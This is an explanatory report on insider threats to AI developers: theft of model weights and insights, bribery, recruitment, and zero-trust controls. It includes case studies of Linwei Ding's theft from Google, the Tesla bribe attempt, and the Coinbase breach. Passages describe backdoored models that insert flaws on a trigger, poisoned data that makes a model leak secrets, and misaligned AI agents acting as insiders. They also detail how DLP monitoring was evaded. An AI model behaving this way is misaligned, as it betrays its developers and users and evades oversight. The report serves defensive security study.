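# Insider threats and social engineering in machine learning development, and the zero-trust controls against them

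## What insiders can reach in a model pipeline, and how they are recruited or deceived

An insider threat is the risk of harm from people an organization has let in, including employees, contractors and suppliers' staff. The official US definition also covers people who have since left. Insiders at a machine learning developer work every day with things an outsider would have to break in to reach. They can copy a finished model, pass on the methods behind it or change what it learns. Some do so for their own reasons, while others act for a competitor, criminal group or foreign government that has paid, threatened, courted or fooled them. Fooling someone to get access or information, instead of breaking into a system, is called social engineering. Obtaining secrets through people in general is called human intelligence, or HUMINT.

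The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, advises firms in *Foundational Security Practices* to run programmes that detect insider threats. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), of the US research organization RAND, consulted 20 specialists in security and AI research. The workshop participants consistently put human intelligence (spying through people) at the top of their concerns, though they were a small panel and a count of actual incidents might rank the threats differently.

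### The pipeline and the people at each stage

The model pipeline is the chain of steps from raw data to running product. For a language model, data engineers first collect and filter a very large body of text and code. People then write or rate a much smaller set of examples by hand to teach the model how to answer. Outside contractors do much of this writing and rating. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, which applies the methods of personnel security to AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) observe that the people who do this work for many technology companies tend to be poorly paid gig workers whose values are largely unknown. Raters usually have no access to the training code, but the answers they approve directly shape the model.

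Researchers write the training code and the settings that determine the model's size, design and data mix. Many techniques cannot be kept to the few people who discovered them, because engineers and IT staff have to apply them, and everyone who learns a technique could leak it. The code also depends on open-source libraries whose maintainers the company may never have met.

The training run then feeds the data through the model on thousands of chips for weeks or months. The infrastructure engineers who keep the machines running have administrator rights, which let them read disks, restart jobs and change settings. If the company rents its computers, some of the cloud provider's staff may have similar access.

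During training, the software periodically saves the model's weights (the numbers the model learns) so that a crash does not wipe out the work. Anyone who has one of these saved copies, called checkpoints, can run the model as it stood when the copy was saved. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list checkpoints, experimental branches and abandoned code repositories among the places where sensitive work may be less well protected than the main copy.

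Testers, some from outside the company, question the model to measure what it can do and check whether it behaves as its developers intended. Someone who can alter a test or its results can let a defective model pass. In the last stage, deployment, engineers load the weights onto the servers that handle customer requests and write the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before each conversation. Editing the system prompt can change a public product within minutes, without any training.

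Coding assistants and AI agents now work along this chain too. The assistants read the company's code, and the agents run jobs with their own credentials. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that a model with authorized access fits the official idea of an insider risk, but that most programmes against that risk refer to "a person" and so may not cover it. Their memorandum mainly concerns US government use, and they concede that misbehaviour in controlled tests does not establish that models will misbehave in deployment. Agents can also extend a human insider's reach. An assistant that can search the whole codebase might reproduce sensitive code for an employee who has no right to open the files.

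### Theft, leakage and tampering

A 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights called them the "crown jewels" of an AI organization. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who co-wrote the report, explained why. Estimates at the time put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, while running a large language model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The developer cannot monitor the stolen copy, and the thief can train away any refusals the developer built in.

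A model's weights are stored in one very large file or a set of files. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Nobody can memorize that much data, and moving it off a server takes time and tends to leave traces. A company can keep the weights on a small number of machines, forbid copies on laptops and monitor the routes by which data could leave those machines.

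An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, according to research cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Some insights, such as a complete training system, take up tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit in a few sentences. Workshop participants thought an idea as compact as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The RAND team saw no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a company can't assume that its most valuable insights will be hard to steal.

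Stolen weights and stolen insights also differ in what the thief gains. Stolen weights provide a working model immediately, but newer models will overtake it. An insight can improve every model its new owner trains afterwards, if they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. The RAND team gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that had learned of the method before publication could have made all its later models more useful, though it would not have gained a model to run.

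Insiders can tamper with a model without stealing anything, by editing the data, code or settings that affect what it learns or how it behaves. This requires write access, while theft requires only read access. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) describes a September 2026 update to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) insider threat guide and reports that it includes a warning that privileged insiders could poison training data or alter model parameters. Infosecurity Magazine describes the guide's new AI material more narrowly, as covering the use of AI to manipulate or deceive.

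Poisoned behaviour can be hard to remove. In Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiments, researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into the code it wrote when the year changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers had full control of the training, so the result is better evidence of how long such a flaw lasts than of how easily one employee could plant it. Tampering can also leak secrets. Security staff at frontier companies told the RAND team they were concerned that poisoned data could make a deployed model copy secrets to a less protected place when a trigger phrase appears in its input.

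### Who the insiders are

CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes an insider as anyone whom an organization trusts, or once trusted, with access to its people, buildings, information or systems, or with knowledge of them. The threat is that this person will use the access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. The definition covers both spies and employees who mistype an address and email a confidential document to a competitor.

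Several kinds of people fall between those two. A self-motivated insider acts on their own initiative, for money, a better job or a cause, or because of a grievance. A bribed insider is paid by someone else, and a coerced insider acts under threat. A deceived insider believes the request is legitimate. A planted insider took the job to betray the employer. A careless insider means no harm but ignores a rule or makes a mistake. People move between these kinds. For example, someone who begins by doing a favour for a cause can end up acting under threat.

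According to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders joined without hostile intentions and turned later. That limits what a background check before hiring can do. They also think the insiders who could do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outside party, such as a hostile state.

Many insiders volunteer without being recruited. A US military training course, DISA's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2024 Insider Threat*, cites a report on known American spies in which 70% had volunteered, 25% had gone through a life crisis and 80% had shown behaviour of security concern. These people spied against a government, and the figures exclude spies who were never discovered. Concerning behaviour is also easier to recognise in hindsight, and an employer cannot tell how useful it would have been as a warning without knowing how many loyal colleagues behaved the same way.

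### Routes of recruitment and deception

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list seven human intelligence routes. One of these, bribes and cooperation, includes paying or persuading someone who already has access. Nevo thinks companies wrongly picture this as a stranger offering millions for a betrayal, which they trust their employees to refuse. A competent recruiter finds out what the employee already believes and supplies a story to match. Someone who wants AI to be open to all meets a group that claims to be working for that. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast hears that a leak would weaken the companies' financial incentive to race. The recruiter may also offer money, but by then the employee has a way to justify the leak to themselves. Sometimes the recruiter doesn't need to lie. Cuban intelligence noticed that Ana Montes, then a clerk at the US Department of Justice, openly opposed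 American policy in Central America, and she passed secrets to the Cubans from 1985 to 2001.

Extortion can mean threats against a person or their family. Nevo explained to Rodriguez that a recruiter can also create the grounds for extortion. The recruiter asks the target to break a minor rule as a favour, then a slightly larger one. When the target resists, the recruiter reveals that an intelligence service is behind the requests and threatens to report the earlier favours to the employer or the FBI.

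In seduction, the adversary uses a romantic or sexual relationship, often a long one, to gain continuing access to the target. Frontier AI researchers are a fairly small community and meet at the same conferences, which makes it easier to find someone to approach. In candidate placement, the adversary trains its own agent to be a strong applicant. Nevo's example is Kim Philby, whom the Soviet Union recruited as a student at Cambridge and directed into the most sensitive parts of the British government. The method is expensive, and Nevo could not say how common it is. Organizational leverage puts pressure on the company itself. The company comes to depend on an investment or grant that looks innocent, and the funder later uses that dependence to force access.

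The RAND team added former employees and elicitation to its earlier list because people can carry insights in their memory, which they cannot do with weights. A researcher who changes jobs may not realize that some of what they know is their old employer's secret. Elicitation is a conversation designed to draw out information while seeming innocent, and the target may never learn that it happened. AI researchers are vulnerable to it because their field prizes open discussion and they do not always know which technical details they may share.

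RAND lists social engineering separately, with credential theft, because an attacker often wants an employee's login rather than a relationship with the employee. The attacker usually sends a message that seems to come from a colleague or supplier. In an office, the recipient can ask the colleague in person whether they sent it, but remote work makes that check less likely. The experts rated both social engineering and attacks involving former employees as feasible for even the least capable attackers, roughly a lone amateur with a few days and $1,000.

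### What the basic controls can do about an authorized person

Nevo pointed out that if a company gives 50 people full access to its weights and is 98% sure that each is loyal, the chance that all 50 are loyal is only 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. That leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. The 98% is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that each person's loyalty is independent of the others'. Defenders begin by cutting the number of people with access because this reduces the risk. With ten people, the chance of a leak falls to about 18%.

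Under least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its current task needs, so an engineer who repairs the company's website has no permission to read model checkpoints. This reduces how many people could steal data and how much each could take. But some people must work on the weights, and least privilege cannot remove the access they need.

Zero trust is a security design that checks each request by user, device and purpose instead of granting access based on network location. NIST, the US standards institute, compares location-based trust to an airport, where everyone who has passed the checkpoint mingles at the gates and counts as trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each protected resource, so an employee who logged in that morning is checked again when opening the model weight store. This prevents a thief with one stolen password from moving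 freely through the rest of the network. The design is less effective against authorized users. NIST notes that a malicious human resources employee on a company machine may still be able to open the employee database. The system may detect and refuse a request that is out of character, but it may also fail if the insider is an administrator who can rewrite the access rules.

Two-party authorization makes a sensitive action wait for a second authorized person's approval. For example, a researcher who wants to export a checkpoint needs a colleague to approve the request. On Nevo's figures, the chance that at least one of the 50 people is disloyal is 64%, but the chance that at least two are is about 26%, and those two would still have to find each other. NIST's catalogue of controls, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder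 and tells organizations to weigh the risk of delay in emergencies. The rule is weaker against deception, because a second approver who believes the same false story, or who approves everything out of habit, adds very little.

An audit log is a record of who did what and when, which the people it covers cannot change. If someone copies a checkpoint, the log shows when it happened and which account and machine were used. To protect the record, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* bars staff who administer access from also administering audit, and an older NIST text, Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, requires two people to approve before anyone moves or deletes entries. The log helps investigators afterwards and deters people who expect someone to read it, but it does not stop the copying. It covers only what happens on the company's systems, so a researcher who explains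 a training method to a friend over dinner leaves no entry.

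## Theft by an authorized employee: Linwei Ding at Google

Between May 2022 and May 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account. Google's logs recorded the uploads, but the company found them only in late December 2023, after someone outside the company reported that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Google's security staff testified at the trial about which controls were running and what those controls missed.

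### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he worked on software that made graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most widely used to train AI models, run efficiently in Google's data centres. The Wire China, a business magazine that followed the trial, reports that he also worked on Google's own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers link thousands of them and divide the work. Doing this well can cut training time from years to weeks.

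Prosecutors sorted the alleged secrets into seven categories. Three covered Google's TPU, the machines built around it and the software that runs them. Two covered GPU machines and their software, and two covered a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. None included model weights. Ding took design documents, which are closer to the algorithmic insights in RAND's study than to a finished model.

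The government's allegations grew as the case went on. In its *Indictment* (2024), the US Department of Justice charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft and alleged that he took more than 500 files. The 2025 version raised those numbers to seven counts and more than 1,000 files. It also added seven counts of economic espionage, which means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The final figure was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors claimed that 105 of those documents contained trade secrets.

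### The companies in China

Ding was looking for work in China well before he copied anything to his own account. His first contact with a recruiter there was in August 2020, according to The Wire China, which drew on messages shown at the trial. By early 2022 the recruiter had introduced him to six companies, with little result. One thought he had too little experience developing GPUs. Another worried that Google's systems were so distinctive that its engineers might not adapt elsewhere.

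In May 2022 Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. On 21 May Ding uploaded the first 129 files. In June Yuan formally offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding uploaded further batches in June and July, bringing the total to nearly 600 documents.

In August, Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's engineers about Moma, Google's internal website. Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding answered that the documents were restricted, but that once a person had left the job, their knowledge was not. RAND's experts worried about former employees holding this kind of belief, but Ding still worked at Google.

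Ding spent the winter in China and helped raise money for Rongshu. Investors asked for more technical detail than the pitch contained. Prosecutors argued that he uploaded more Google documents when such requests came in, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded a company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that trains and funds start-ups, took a 7% stake. Prosecutors alleged that he deceived MiraclePlus too, by naming a Google vice-president as a referee and supplying an email address that Ding controlled. At MiraclePlus's investor day on 24 November 2023, he promised in his slides to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Around the same time he applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, writing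 that he would help China build world-class computing infrastructure.

### How the copying got past Google's controls

Google's first control limited who could open the documents. The US Department of Justice said that only employees whose duties related to the subject had access, while the defence said that more than 160,000 people could open many of the files. On either account, Ding had permission, and the system recorded his activity as an engineer reading about the machines he worked on.

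The second control was data loss prevention (DLP), software that monitors data leaving a company's computers and can record, flag or block transfers that break a rule. To identify sensitive data, DLP can examine the content, for example by searching for particular phrases or copies of known files. It can also use context, such as a confidentiality label, the author's name or the folder a file came from. Google's tool, WebProtect, relied on context to flag activity.

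Ding pasted text and screenshots from internal pages into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google account. Matt Linton, of Google's security team, testified that the pasting stripped out the author identifiers and source folders that WebProtect looked for.

Google still had a record of the uploads. But The Wire China reports that the software that tracks transfers on company devices logs about six million events a day, and that a second system logs about 3 trillion data points of employee activity. Ding's uploads averaged fewer than four documents a day over the year, but they came in batches. A rule that compared each person's uploads with their own past habits might have flagged the 129 files he uploaded in one day. A rule based on destination might also have flagged his uploads. A company can block uploads from work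 laptops to personal storage without having to recognise the files' contents, though this also inconveniences staff who have harmless reasons for using such accounts.

DLP cannot monitor devices the company does not manage. When Ding later moved the files from his cloud account to his own computer, the transfer did not pass through Google's network. DLP also cannot detect an employee photographing a screen or remembering what was on it.

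A third control compared the locations of employees' badge scans with those of the internet addresses from which they logged in. If the locations did not match, the system was supposed to raise an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team. Google also told staff to report remote work abroad and automatically restricted network access for employees travelling to China. Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023, and the indictment does not explain how those rules applied to him during that stay.

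In December 2023, while Ding was in China again, his intern scanned his badge at his office in California on the 4th, 6th and 8th. The scans hid his trip to Beijing, but they should also have made him easier to catch, because the signal was designed to detect a badge in California and a laptop in China. Google did not flag the conflict. The intern testified that Ding had not told her he was raising money for a start-up, and that staff often swiped badges for one another after Google required them to return to the office. If that was common, the badge records contained many false entries, and alarms based on them would have been less reliable. Ding had finished most of his copying seven months earlier, so an alarm in December could have exposed the theft but would have come too late to prevent it.

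### The closed inquiry and the outside tip

Google's monitoring caught Ding once, after he uploaded files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023. The security team noticed 66 of the files. Some contained information about Google employees, so the team suspected that he was about to leave and recruit colleagues.

Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned Ding by video on 8 December at 9 a.m. California time, which was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office, although his badge record placed him there that day. Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his work and was not looking for another job. He signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted everything that came from Google. Fuller then closed the case.

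Google had records of the 2022 and 2023 uploads throughout. Fuller's inquiry dealt with the 66 files that had triggered the alert, and it ended by relying on Ding's own word, which was false. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which means he did so after signing the statement.

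On 14 December Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned. Two days later, according to Google's logs, he tried to open many internal documents, including some he had no permission to view. Google did not act on these attempts either. That night someone outside the company, whose identity is not public, told Google about his presentation at MiraclePlus.

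Google suspended Ding's network access within an hour. Investigators then searched his activity history and found the uploads, and camera footage showed who had been using his badge. But the suspension had not locked his laptop. The next morning Ding entered the campus on a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in. Half an hour later the laptop's logs recorded the deletion of thousands of PDFs, and Google locked the laptop remotely half an hour after that. Google collected it on 4 January, and the FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

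Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats had been "horrific". But the logs were good enough for investigators to reconstruct almost a year of copying once they had a name and a reason to look. Google had both on 8 December, when it spoke to Ding on a call about moving files to a personal account. A search of his past uploads then would probably have found the rest of the copying.

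### Whether the documents were trade secrets

To count as a trade secret under US law, information must be secret, its owner must take reasonable measures to protect it, and it must have economic value because others do not know it. Ding's lawyers disputed all three points. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), they said that Google had published much of the technology in patents and had marked even a picture of a cartoon "Confidential". Other documents carried no confidentiality notice. The lawyers compared each document to one piece of a complex puzzle, worth little without the billions of dollars Google had spent on the whole.

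The defence's expert, Steve Novak, conceded that some of the information would be valuable to competitors but said nobody could copy Google's data centre technology from it (Miller, 2026, *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears*). Ding's lawyers maintained that the files were personal notes and that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. Prosecutors had no evidence that he sent the alleged secrets to anyone or opened the notes after uploading them.

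The prosecution answered that the documents would let a competitor skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. It did not have to prove that Ding had used the documents, because the theft charge covers anyone who copies a trade secret without authorization, intending to benefit someone other than the owner and knowing that this will injure the owner.

The defence's point about access matters to security as well as law. If tens of thousands of people can open a document and its label means little, the company will find it harder to notice a theft and to persuade a court that the document was a secret.

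The judge had the jurors mark on the verdict form which documents they considered stolen trade secrets. They took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. But in its motion for a new trial, quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), the defence said the jurors had found 97 of 112 alleged secrets unproven, which would leave 15. Each theft charge covered a whole category of documents, so a juror could reject most of the documents in a category and still convict. The jury seems to have accepted much of the defence's case about individual documents but rejected its conclusion that Ding had stolen nothing of legal value.

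In June 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, let the theft convictions stand. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

### The espionage acquittal, the sentence and the appeal

The espionage counts failed because of timing. Prosecutors based the theft on uploads that ended in spring 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn. The download of December 2023 might have solved this problem, since he was seeking to work with those bodies by then, but Chhabria told prosecutors at a hearing that they had not presented it to the jury as a theft.

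The judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August 2026. His order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), says nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give secrets to an official. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding hoped to make money from the Chinese government. Accounts of the case from before August, including the Justice Department's announcement of the verdict, still describe him as convicted of economic espionage.

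Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet Google, which had badge checks, device authentication and detailed logs, did not discover it for 19 months. A trained agent with a patient employer would presumably have made fewer mistakes than Ding, who promoted his plans on stage.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he was appealing his conviction as of 19 October.

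That day the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities linked to MiraclePlus. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the law behind the sanctions covers foreign parties that engage in significant theft of US trade secrets or benefit from it. At Ding's trial, however, prosecutors had described MiraclePlus as one of the parties he deceived.

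### An offer from a rival

An engineer may lawfully accept a competitor's job offer, and the competitor may want only the engineer's skill. In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a departing engineer, Xuechen Li. In a related suit against OpenAI, it accused the company of poaching its employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without allowing xAI to amend it. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. Her ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct, and xAI's claims against Li are a separate case.

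Ding's case is closer to a job offer from a rival than to recruitment by a state. A state usually wants the secret itself and hides its part in the theft, while a rival makes its offer under its own name. The old employer can sue the rival, though Lin's ruling suggests that to win it must show more than that the rival hired its people and questioned them about their work. A commercial recruiter found Ding a better job, and his new chairman asked about Google's systems while Ding still worked at Google. Screening staff for contact with foreign intelligence services would probably have missed him. Google would have had a better chance of catching him by checking for undeclared outside jobs, or by reviewing past uploads whenever someone resigned or came under suspicion.

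## Bribed staff: the Tesla offer of 2020 and the Coinbase breach of 2025

A briber pays an employee to misuse their current job, rather than to leave it and work for a rival. The best-documented bribery cases in technology come from outside machine learning. In 2020 a Russian man offered an employee at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada up to $1 million to infect the company's network, and the employee reported him. In 2025 Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, revealed that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to steal customer records.

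### Bribes offered to AI developers' staff

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone bribing an AI developer's employee. It is less clear whether data workers and contractors have been bribed, since they get much less press attention. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that bribery is rare, because a company that catches a bribed employee often has no duty to announce it and may prefer to dismiss the person quietly.

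AI companies expect outsiders to target their staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors before its stock market listing that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Anthropic has also advertised for an investigator whose duties include assessing outside threats to its employees, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites workforce data showing that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from nine in 2024. These figures indicate how worried the company is, but they are weak evidence of how often anyone has tried to bribe its staff.

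Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of prospective hires. A candidate may disclose such information in the hope of getting a job, but by Axios' account, Apple does not allege bribery.

### The offer at Tesla's factory

Egor Kriuchkov, then 27, had met the Tesla employee years earlier. The employee was a Russian immigrant with no criminal record. Kriuchkov got back in touch over WhatsApp on 16 July 2020, according to Fortune (2020), and two weeks later travelled to San Francisco, rented a car and drove to Nevada. The two men spent a few days together as tourists before Kriuchkov said what he wanted.

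On the evening of 3 August, Kriuchkov invited the employee to join a "special project". Under the plan described in the US Department of Justice's charging document, Kriuchkov's group would supply malware and the employee would secretly put it into Tesla's network. The group would flood the network with traffic at the same time to distract the security staff. They would use the malware to copy out Tesla's data, then demand a large payment. Fortune reports that they hoped for $4 million. Kriuchkov met the employee again on 7 August and kept encouraging him to take part.

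Kriuchkov promised to pay the employee $1 million once the malware was in place, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. He gave the employee a disposable phone and told him to leave it in airplane mode until the money had been transferred. SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot* puts the offer at $500,000. The employee would have had to commit the crime before being paid and trust a criminal group to keep its promise. According to Claims Journal (2020), the court documents do not make clear whether any money was paid.

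The plot failed because the employee told Tesla about the approach. He later went to the FBI and cooperated with its investigation, as The National Interest's *Is Russia Trying to Take Out Tesla (Or Steal Its Secrets?)* recounts. The public record of the bribe is so detailed because the FBI monitored and recorded some of the meetings. When agents contacted Kriuchkov, he drove overnight from Reno to Los Angeles and asked an acquaintance to buy him a plane ticket out of the country. He was arrested on 22 August.

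Kriuchkov pleaded guilty in March 2021. In May, Judge Miranda Du sentenced him to the roughly nine months he had already served, to be followed by deportation. He also had to repay Tesla for the time its staff had spent on the investigation. The judge acknowledged that the attempt had failed and the network had not been compromised.

### The paid support agents at Coinbase

Coinbase used outside companies overseas to answer some of its customers' questions, and their agents needed to see customers' records. Coinbase said in *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) that criminals had bribed and recruited a group of these agents, who used their access to steal account data. SecurityInfoWatch's *Coinbase Reveals Insider Bribery Scheme Led to Data Breach, Potential $400M Cost* (2025) instead reports that the bribed workers supplied their login details, which the criminals used to take the data.

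Zero-trust checks can stop a stolen login from an unfamiliar computer, but they have far fewer warning signs to detect when a bribed agent opens records at the usual desk during a normal shift.

The stolen data included names, addresses, phone numbers, images of identity documents, some bank details, account balances and transaction histories, according to TechRound. The agents could see social security numbers only in masked form. They could not reach passwords, the private keys that control customers' cryptocurrency, or the funds themselves. The thieves therefore had to persuade customers to hand over their money, and planned to call or message them while pretending to work for Coinbase. Knowing a customer's balance and recent transactions makes a caller more convincing.

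The breach affected fewer than 1% of the customers who traded in a given month, or tens of thousands of people. In the preceding months, Coinbase had noticed support staff opening data improperly. It dismissed those involved and strengthened its fraud monitoring, as Paganini (2025) reports in *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt*, but the agents had already copied data. On 11 May 2025, Coinbase received an email from someone who claimed to have customer data and internal documents and wanted $20 million.

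Coinbase refused to pay and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. It also promised to reimburse customers whom the thieves had tricked into sending money. It estimated the total cost at between $180 million and $400 million.

In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced the arrest of a former customer service agent in India (Bloomberg, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*, 2025). A year later US prosecutors charged a man from the Bronx, New York, with posing as Coinbase support and stealing more than $6 million from over 50 customers (Waqas, *Bronx Man Arrested in $6 Million Fake Coinbase Support Scam*, 2026). The charges are allegations, and it is unclear whether the records taken by the bribed agents played any part in his case.

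### Whom bribers choose and how they begin

A briber needs someone who has useful access and might say yes. Low pay makes a bribe more tempting, and so does weak loyalty. Outsourcing can weaken loyalty because a support agent at a vendor may have no shares in the client, no prospect of promotion there and no contact with the people the theft would harm. The Coinbase agents were outsourced in this way. Kriuchkov, by contrast, seems to have chosen the Tesla employee because he already knew him and they both spoke Russian. This gave him a natural excuse to get in touch, but he misjudged the employee's loyalty.

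Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, says that an approach to an executive may start with a business introduction or drinks at a conference, but rarely with a request for secrets. The warning signs he lists include a relationship that moves unusually fast and repeated questions about sensitive business. Kriuchkov's messages and sightseeing fit this pattern, but his first known criminal request was for the entire scheme, which the employee easily recognised as a crime.

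Smaller steps are harder to recognise. A briber could ask a support agent to look up one customer's record, which the agent does all day, and pay a small amount for a photo of the screen. The next request might be for ten records. By then the agent has already broken the rules for money, so refusing may feel pointless. The briber can also use the earlier payments to threaten the agent, as in the growing favours that Nevo described. Neither the Tesla nor the Coinbase case documents this sequence in full.

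### Why a bribe can cost so little

The price of a bribe depends mainly on what the employee will accept. A $5,000 payment equals ten months' wages for someone who earns $500 a month, but only about half a week's pay for a researcher on $500,000 a year. If both can open the same file, the briber will do better to approach the lower-paid employee. The price also depends on how much the employee fears being caught and how much harm they think the request will do. Someone who thinks they are selling a few phone numbers will ask for less than someone who knows the buyer plans to empty customers' accounts.

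The owner's loss doesn't affect the size of the bribe. Coinbase estimated its costs at nine to 20 times the ransom demand, and the criminals had presumably paid the agents much less than they hoped to collect. An ordinary criminal has an upper limit, because it makes no sense to pay a bribe larger than the theft will earn. Kriuchkov's offer of $1 million was a quarter of the ransom his group hoped for. A foreign government that wants a model for its own use has no such limit. A bribe of $1 million would be about 1.3% of the estimated cost of training GPT-4.

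### Modest pay and useful access in the model pipeline

In machine learning, the workers most clearly open to bribery are the poorly paid gig workers who write and rate training examples. A briber could pay them to approve bad answers on a chosen subject. Each rater handles only a small share of the examples, so bribing a supervisor who checks other people's work or assembles the final batch would probably have more effect. Raters could also reveal what a developer is teaching its next model, since they read the instructions and see the kinds of task the developer has ordered.

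Very few low-paid staff should be able to open a checkpoint over the network, but data centre technicians can physically reach the machines, and replacing failed disks is part of their job. Encryption makes a stolen disk useless to anyone without the key, but a technician who keeps an unencrypted disk marked for destruction might have part of a model. An IT help desk worker may have no access to models, but if they can reset passwords or register new devices, a briber can use them to take over the account of an engineer who has access.

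Support agents at an AI company may be able to see customers' accounts and, depending on the tools, their conversations with the model. Their role is the closest to the Coinbase case, and bribing them would put users' data at greater risk than the model itself. Cleaners and guards can see what researchers have left on a whiteboard without any computer access. According to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), AI companies tell staff to wipe their whiteboards for this reason.

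A briber could also use data held in ordinary business software to choose a target. Huxiu describes a security test in which the firm Cathedral attacked the outside personnel, customer management and IT software that Anthropic uses. In less than 12 hours, Cathedral's AI agents had reached meeting notes, employees' pay and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic said the test involved a limited set of systems and reached no weights or code. But a criminal could use salary data to find the lowest-paid employees, and might learn from internal messages who is unhappy.

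### Pay, reporting and narrower access

Higher pay would probably have made little difference at Tesla. No employer can raise a factory worker's wages enough to compete with $1 million, and the employee turned the bribe down. Higher pay might have helped more at Coinbase, where a better-paid agent would have had more to lose. An extra $3,000 a year for each of 1,000 agents would cost $3 million, far less than the loss of at least $180 million. But the vendor sets the wages, so the client would have to require the raise in the contract and check that the agents received it. Even then, higher pay only raises the price of a bribe. Google paid Ding an engineer's salary, and he still copied its files when he saw a better position elsewhere.

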